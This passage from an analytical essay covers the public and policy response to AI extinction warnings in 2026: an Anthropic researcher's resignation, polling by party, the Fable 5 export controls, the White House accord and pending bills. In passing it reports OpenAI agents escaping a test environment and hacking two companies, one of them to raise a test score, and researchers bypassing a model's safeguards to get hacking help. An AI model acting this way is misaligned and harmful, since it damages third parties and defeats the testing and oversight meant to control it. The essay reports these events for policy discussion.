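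Low public interest can even help a small group of persuaders. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions largely decide what happens on issues the public doesn't care much about. They use this to argue for mobilising the public, since AI companies have far more lobbyists than their critics do. But it also means that a few well-briefed legislators can have more influence on an obscure subject than on one that millions of voters care about.

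So far ControlAI has mainly asked the lawmakers who support it to lend their names. Voting against their own party for a law that wealthy companies oppose would be a greater political risk, and they would need voters' support to take it. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but said that acting on it was impossible without public support.

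## The resignation of September 2026 and the public response

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. Few people had heard of him, but he drew more attention to extinction risk in a week than campaigners had in years. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

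### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his posts at length. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sounded sensible in the press but admitted their fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

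He told CNN that existing models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale, although they might hack into infrastructure and do a lot of damage. He feared later systems that would improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. He suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

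Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Like Coxon, he did not consider current models an extinction threat. Two other Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Joe Benton called it broadly accurate, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

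### Why this warning spread so far

Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. But the warning also got attention outside X. According to Hindustan Times, parents at a school hockey match asked the congressman Josh Gottheimer what was going on, a Miami pastor took questions about AI at Bible study, and traffic to Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record.

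Seniority does not explain the difference. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Geoffrey Hinton had a far greater reputation when he left Google in 2023, and so did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, when he left in the same month as Leike. The surprise of hearing such a warning from inside a company known for its concern with safety does not explain the difference either, because Sharma had also worked at Anthropic.

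Coxon's message may explain some of the response. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but the line he quotes from it, about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about how OpenAI was managed. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril but did not tell as clear a story. Coxon said that the people building a product thought it might kill everyone, and gave a date. Readers could understand that without knowing about AI. Still, Eliezer Yudkowsky had been at least as blunt since 2023 and had never reached so many people.

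It was more unusual for colleagues to confirm the warning. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, had heard former employees make such claims before and found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation. Companies normally contradict a departing critic or say nothing, but here the person in charge of the relevant research agreed with him within a day. Insiders had confirmed the danger before, however. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the CAIS statement in 2023, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The new element was perhaps Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan, which is harder to mistake for a boast about a powerful product.

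The July letter followed an incident that had made loss of control easier to imagine. OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models. Neither company knew about the intrusion at first. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) lists it among several recent breaches by agents from large technology companies. Coxon called such events "warning shots" and used this one to support his argument. Unlike earlier campaigners, he could point to an AI that had already escaped its makers' control, though with nothing like fatal results.

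The hack probably made people more willing to believe Coxon, but it did not cause this sort of alarm by itself, since two months passed between it and his post. PauseAI's recruitment rose after the hack and rose much more in the week of the resignation.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centres. He notes that they were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google, that Sharma's post appeared just as opinion was turning against them, and that by September most Americans opposed them. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130bn in the first quarter of 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August, with similar increases in both parties. On this account, Coxon's warning reached people who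 were already angry with the industry.

There is some evidence against this. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026), opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points between spring and summer, to 61%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed at 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If anger about data centres had been turning people against AI in general, both figures should have risen. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as distinct. The opposition to data centres could still have helped Coxon indirectly, because it had already drawn the attention of editors and politicians to AI.

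### How a claim can spread by repetition

Lichtenberg's last explanation is Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible whatever the evidence. Jimmy Kimmel discussed the warning on his television show, and the actor Matt Damon and the singer Sheryl Crow joined in. Although they were unlikely to know more about superintelligence than their audiences, they repeated the claim to them.

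Economists have a more exact model of a related process, the information cascade. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and everyone has a private hunch about it that is right 60% of the time. People take turns saying whether they believe it, after hearing all the earlier answers. The first two have hunches in favour, so they say yes. The third has a hunch against, but sensibly says yes too, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that faces the same choice, so a thousand people can agree because of two hunches.

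If the claim is true, the chance that the first two people both have hunches in favour is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If it is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The crowd is therefore wrong in 16 out of 52 such cases, about 31%, and the thousandth person to say yes adds no further evidence.

The September response was only partly a cascade. Hubinger, Marks and Benton knew Anthropic themselves, so their agreement is further evidence of what its staff believed. People who looked up existential risk on Wikipedia were at least checking for themselves. But a cascade would help explain why one post got a hundred times as many views as another with a similar message. Lichtenberg notes that something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can start a cascade. Coxon also had an early advantage, because his warning appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* and he was interviewed on CNN on the day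 he resigned. Days earlier, OpenAI leaders including Sam Altman had said that AI was entering a frightening phase.

Nobody can measure how much each of these causes contributed, because there is only one hugely successful warning and a handful of earlier ones to compare it with. The hack and the replies from colleagues seem the most likely to have made the warning more believable. Luck and good publicity may have contributed as much to the number of views as either of those did.

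### What Americans told pollsters

Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico five to seven days after the resignation. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the widely reported finding that 63% thought AI could destroy humanity. That total includes 26% who saw a moderate risk. Only 37% put the risk higher, with 20% seeing a significant risk and 17% considering such destruction almost certain.

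Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported an even higher figure. It found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. But a similar YouGov question about what AI could do had produced slightly higher figures in both parties in August 2023, so the Quinnipiac result is poor evidence that Coxon changed many minds.

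In October, when the news had moved on somewhat, a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is close to the 37% in Politico's poll who saw a significant risk or near-certainty. The two polls offered different answer options, so the gap does not show that fear had faded.

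People were more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but more worried about people using them to do harm. Coxon's warning was mainly about AI acting on its own, the less common fear in both polls.

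Majorities wanted AI development to slow down, but fewer people wanted it to stop. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% bad. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also found more support for slowing down than for stopping. In late September, 64% told the AP-NORC Center (2026) that AI was developing too fast.

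In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause, compared with 57% in an April 2023 YouGov poll that presented no arguments. But Politico's question was not neutral. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, people chose between pausing, because AI was already good enough and the risks needed reducing, and continuing, because more advanced AI could bring important benefits. Someone who wanted a pause but thought today's AI was not good enough had no option that fully matched their view. The lower figure therefore does not establish that support for a pause had fallen.

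### Where the parties differ

Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every question in the table with results by party. For Politico's poll, the party columns group respondents by their vote in the 2024 presidential election.

| Poll in 2026 | Adults asked | What people had to say | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September (The Blaze) | 2,064 | The risk of AI destroying humanity is at least moderate | 63% | About 70% | About 60% |
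| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September (The Blaze) | 2,064 | AI development should pause | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September (The Straits Times) | 1,277 | Slowing AI development would be good | 55% | – | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (Pointer) | 2,140 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | They are concerned AI could threaten human survival | 73% | – | – |
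| ABC/Post/Ipsos, published 21 October (The Pulse of NH) | – | The risk of human extinction is high | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, published 21 October (The Pulse of NH) | – | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% |

Some of these gaps are large. AP-NORC found a 22-point difference between Democrats and Republicans, far more than the margin of error on that difference, which is about 6.4 points (based on margins of 4.3 for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans). But the same share of each candidate's voters, 17%, called the destruction of humanity almost certain. More Trump voters favoured a pause (44%) than opposed one (40%), despite the president's position. CBS found that views on AI did not closely follow party.

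A party divide on extinction may nevertheless be opening. In the August 2023 poll, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say that AI could threaten the human race. Since then, President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax" and argued that slowing down would help China. Voters often take their views from their party's leaders, which could explain why only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction in October. The two polls' questions differ too much to be sure that Republican views have changed, but repeating the 2023 question would settle it.

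### Whether opinion changed after the resignation

All the polls in the table were taken after the resignation, so on their own they cannot show what it changed. But Reuters/Ipsos asked one question both before and after it. The share who said AI was having a negative effect on society was 36% in August and 39% in the poll of 17–20 September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March.

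The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August figure comes from the national poll that Ipsos (2026) ran on 21–24 August, that sample had 1,215 people and a margin of 2.9 points. The margin on the difference is then √(3² + 2.9²), or about 4.2 points. The true change could range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so the poll does not establish that opinion moved.

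This conclusion would hold whichever August poll the figure came from, because the 3-point margin of error in Ipsos's September poll alone was as large as the rise. Each poll would have needed at least 2,000 people to distinguish a 3-point change from chance.

A real rise might also have had other causes. In the same September poll, Trump's approval rating fell to 32%, his lowest in any Reuters/Ipsos survey. Bénin Web TV's *Trump tombe à 32 % d'approbation, le coût de la vie pèse* (2026) links the fall to living costs and the war with Iran. Gloom about these problems could have affected Americans' answers about AI.

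Quinnipiac has asked a similar question over a longer period. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and at the end of September 53% did. Opinion did not get worse between the two polls, even though the resignation, the hack and the summer's protests all happened in that time. However, the question only covers daily life, and a person could believe Coxon without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse.

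One repeated question did show a clear change. The AP-NORC Center's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 52% thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, up from 44% in 2025. Because the comparison spans a whole year, it cannot separate Coxon's effect from the effects of data centres, hacks and fears about jobs, and most of the rise could have happened before he resigned.

None of these repeated questions mentions extinction. YouGov's question, on which 45% said they were concerned in spring 2026, would be the best one to ask again. So far, there is strong evidence that attention changed suddenly but only weak evidence that opinion did. Many people who had already told pollsters they feared AI may simply have started talking about it.

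### Whether people cared more

Attention was high in September, when 69 per cent of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but respondents could call both very important, so the question did not show which they would prioritise.

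AI ranked much lower when people had to choose among all the problems in their lives. Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), published three weeks after the resignation, found that 45% of voters named inflation as their top personal concern. Mark Penn, one of the poll's directors, said inflation and the economy were first on voters' minds going into the election. Yet 74% in the same survey favoured a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

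Few voters considered AI a top issue before the resignation. In June, 6% put it among their top two. When Ipsos asked in August for the most important problem facing the country, 22% named the economy, unemployment and jobs, and 13% named threats to democracy. AI had no category of its own among the fourteen named problems, the least common of which drew 1% of answers, and "other" drew 7%. The June question would have to be asked again to measure how much AI's salience rose, but AI still did not rank high among the issues that decided votes in November.

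In the October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% of greater inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Hacking may have come top partly because it had been in the news all summer. These figures measure how likely people thought each outcome was rather than how much they cared about it, but they suggest that extinction had not replaced people's other fears six weeks after the warning.

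### What the critics said

The *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times republished described the view that AI will lead to human extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. Even some who thought AI could cause extinction considered it unlikely and preventable. This fairly corrects anyone who took the posts to mean that AI companies expected to kill everyone, but Coxon and Hubinger had said that AI *could* do so. Someone who puts the risk at just over 10% thinks survival much more likely, and would still be right to find the risk intolerable. It is therefore possible that few experts expect extinction while many think the danger is serious.

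Some business leaders dismissed even that possibility. Sean Byrnes, who coaches the heads of technology startups, asked about a dozen of them that week, and none took the threat to humanity seriously because, he explained, they saw AI's mistakes up close. Their experience is good evidence about the products they use, but Coxon agreed that those products could not cause extinction. He was warning about systems that companies had not yet built, and today's errors are a weaker guide to those.

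Newport remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Such failed predictions are a good reason to distrust precise dates, including Coxon's remark to *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. They give less reason to distrust Hubinger's estimate, which allows a decade and would not be refuted if the decade passed safely.

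Another criticism, from Fortune (2026), was that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question. Fortune also noted that he had addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers. Members of the public who believed him had little to do except worry, although others on social media told people to call their legislators. Message tests had already pointed to this weakness in extinction warnings, and Coxon's posts did not fix it.

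Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry questioned Coxon's motives. They suggested that non-profits concerned with AI risk had worked with him on his exit and amplified his posts to win favourable regulation. They cited past ties between such groups and staff at AI companies. Coxon replied that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own and nobody could manufacture such a public response.

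His answer does not make clear how much help he had with publicity, and a CNN interview on the day he resigned suggests some preparation. But activists had publicised warnings for three years without getting close to 100 million views, so organisation alone cannot explain that many views. Any help he had would not affect whether he was right, because people also organise campaigns about real dangers.

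Coxon had an unusually good reply to the charge that such warnings are marketing. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Fortune criticised his message but gave him credit for this. Giving up the shares makes it hard to argue that he was frightening people to sell a product, though it does not prove that his judgement was sound.

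### Distrust of the company leaders

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% worried the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

In Politico's poll, however, about half said that AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Only 24% in the Quinnipiac poll had at least some trust in company leaders. If the two polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans think the executives are sincere but don't trust them.

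This combination makes sense because the more seriously someone takes the warning, the worse it can make the company look for carrying on. A driver who says he may crash and keeps accelerating is probably telling the truth, but his passengers have good reason to want him out of the seat. Newport reacted to Hubinger's and Marks's posts in much this way, under the headline "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people".

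It is less certain that the warnings caused the distrust, or that trust had fallen at all. A single poll cannot show a trend, and people had other reasons to dislike AI companies, such as hacks, lost jobs and data centres. The poll also covered only company leaders. Someone who trusts Altman very little may still trust a researcher who has resigned, or a professor with no shares in the business, so these figures do not show how the public regarded Coxon.

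Distrust of the leaders did not weaken support for controlling AI, and may have strengthened it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting standards. People who believe the danger is real but distrust the companies have a reason to want someone else in charge of safety.

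They had little faith in the politicians who would have to give those officials the job. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. On that subject, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

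## Government action in 2026 and the charge of counterproductive regulation

The federal government had already begun to control AI when Americans told pollsters they trusted neither party to do it. In June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned, federal officials made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of a model. Since 2023, some critics had predicted that warnings of catastrophe would lead to government action that did more harm than good.

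### How a warning could lead to harmful rules

Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause could make catastrophe more likely. Campaigners would choose a pause that covered every country, but she thought one that governments might adopt would probably cover only some Western countries. Developers elsewhere would carry on. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for them, perhaps remotely, and illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. AI would advance more slowly, but less cautious people would do more of the work. Belrose also opposed a worldwide pause, because she thought a government strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny.

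She also expected a pause to slow safety research, since researchers learn by testing their ideas on powerful models and would be stuck with GPT-4. Meanwhile, computer chips would keep improving. The computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a ten-year pause would allow four doublings, so developers would return to hardware with 16 times the computing power for the same money and might make a sudden, dangerous leap. This argument is much weaker for short pauses. Over the six months that the pause letter asked for, the gain would be about 15% (2 to the power of 0.2).

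Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, added that the companies most concerned about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, so unless governments can enforce it on everyone else, it mainly holds back the most careful developers. In March 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argued that a pause is bad politics even if the danger is real.

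Warnings could also do harm without leading to a pause. Officials who see AI as a weapon may take control of it before they have the expertise to judge which models are dangerous, and before there are rules to stop them from abusing that control. Politicians who believe that AI could end humanity may try harder to build it before a rival does, as the essay in Undark suggested. Or they may make a promise that changes little, and the public may then stop asking for anything stronger.

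### The federal measures of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking into computer systems. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

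President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The White House text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". But Trump also told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for companies to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Companies would take part voluntarily, and a clause stated that the order must not be read as authorising compulsory licences.

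Observers disagreed about who had won. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, included the assessment that officials concerned with safety had beaten David Sacks and his allies, who wanted faster development. Trump had earlier refused to sign a nearly identical draft with a 90-day review. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that those who wanted faster development were still in charge. It also noted that the Treasury would run a new clearing house for software vulnerabilities, while the Defense and Homeland Security departments, which have far more technical expertise, would only be consulted.

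The Commerce Department took much stronger action ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around those safeguards and got the model to perform hacking tasks. On 12 June the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

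The controls lasted 19 days. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted them, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies could not use them to work out what the government would accept.

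While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the initial release on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

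### Licensing without a law

No American law requires a company to get government permission before it sells an AI model. In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such a requirement now exists in practice. In his view, the action against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI had seen what happened to its rival, so it had good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit a release. Once the government had also approved the wider launch of GPT-5.6, companies and officials were behaving much as they would under a licensing law.

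The administration had still not published its framework when Conner (2026) returned to the subject on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*, for the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration was still refusing to release it in early November. The question about sharing models could also matter outside the United States, because Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies letting it test their models early.

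Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but people with other politics reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the voluntary programme an involuntary approval system in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but called Washington's action "the worst version" of licensing because officials had acted arbitrarily and after the release.

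Two cases in one month may not amount to a system, which is the argument's weak point. The government also has little legal authority to compel companies that refuse. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a law from Congress. But a company would have to sue, and a threat can work for a long time if none does. De Mooy thinks the labs have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

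### What drove the June measures

AI's hacking ability explains the June measures better than extinction warnings do. Trump's order followed the Mythos announcement and focused on software security, and the action against Anthropic followed a reported failure of safeguards against hacking. According to LawAI, a group that studies AI law, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her to support a federal AI bill. Coxon's resignation and the employees' letter that summer came later, so neither can have prompted any of this.

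But the case against Fable 5 was not very strong. Anthropic said other available models could do the same things and that people who defend computer systems did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. A White House official said anonymously that export controls had been a last resort after officials spent hours "begging them" to cooperate.

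Hostility to Anthropic may account for some of the order's severity. The company had been in a dispute for months with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Transformer suspected that officials were not very frightened of Fable 5 and mainly wanted to hurt a company they disliked. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, but it might explain why the government gave Anthropic an order instead of a request.

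Extinction warnings plausibly still had an indirect influence, though nobody has shown that they did. Anthropic's founders had taken extreme risks seriously for years, which gave them a reason to look for dangerous abilities and publicise what they found. If Mythos had come from a company less interested in safety, the government might have learned of its abilities later, or from an attack.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

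When OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, it said its agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

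A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI supported the aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The modest request made the letter easy to sign but left open when anyone should slow down.

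On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the time had come. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

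Amodei's argument about timing partly matched Belrose's. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the pause letter proposed something useful, but three years too early.

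Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Politicians were in less of a hurry, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 15 September. President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, however, he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four commitments:

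- monitor models during training and use, with controls against unintended hacking and against biological and chemical dangers;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight.

These are sensible precautions, and the second and third could reveal problems a company would prefer not to see. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to write the steps into law "over time" but set no date.

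Trump still described AI as a race. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the event, and he doubted there would be a second place. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported days later that he had refused to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments had still agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

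*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October lawmakers and White House officials had come to regard AI leaders as a serious political liability. This backlash was against the people giving the warnings, though it came only a month after they had been invited to sign an accord with the president.

### Bills, an inquiry and a British proposal

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the list of traits would criminalise AI that already exists. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

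Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had spent months negotiating a less ambitious bipartisan bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Obernolte had wanted a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. If Congress weakened the federal requirements but kept the override, the Act could leave Americans with less protection than before. Conner also mentions a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the same problems.

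The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, already had legal powers it could use. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began over the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

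The FTC can punish unfair or deceptive practices, so it might act against a company that exaggerated its safeguards, but it cannot use that power to limit how capable a model may become. The inquiry could discourage companies from disclosing incidents if they fear their disclosures will become evidence against them. But a company that knows it may have to testify has a stronger reason to describe its safeguards accurately. Nobody outside the commission can yet tell which effect will be larger.

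British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed the idea on 30 November. Burnham's proposal goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised the danger without promising to keep AI under control. But he would struggle to get a worldwide agreement while the American president refuses to work with China on safety.

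| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; companies take part voluntarily | In force, with the framework unpublished |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Lifted, with conditions |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Nobody in law; OpenAI agreed to a request | Ended in July |
| White House accord | Nobody in law; six companies promised to follow it | Signed, with no means of enforcement |
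| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would bind AI developers | Not passed |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Would bind frontier developers and limit state laws | Not passed |
| FTC inquiry | Companies and people who receive legal demands | Demanding testimony when last reported, in October |
| Burnham's global pact | Would bind the countries that joined | A proposal |

Only the export-control order stopped anyone from using an AI model, and the government issued it before the public alarm of September. VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January.

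### How people who shared the concern fell out

Amodei and many of his later critics agreed on the CAIS statement in 2023, but by late 2026 they had to decide what to do and disagreed about almost every step.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted in September that a commercial race could make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If every company slowed down, Anthropic might keep its lead. This is a reason to let someone else make the decisions, but not to think that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

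On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also complained that in February Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Presumably some disliked Anthropic for its warnings and others for failing to act on them.

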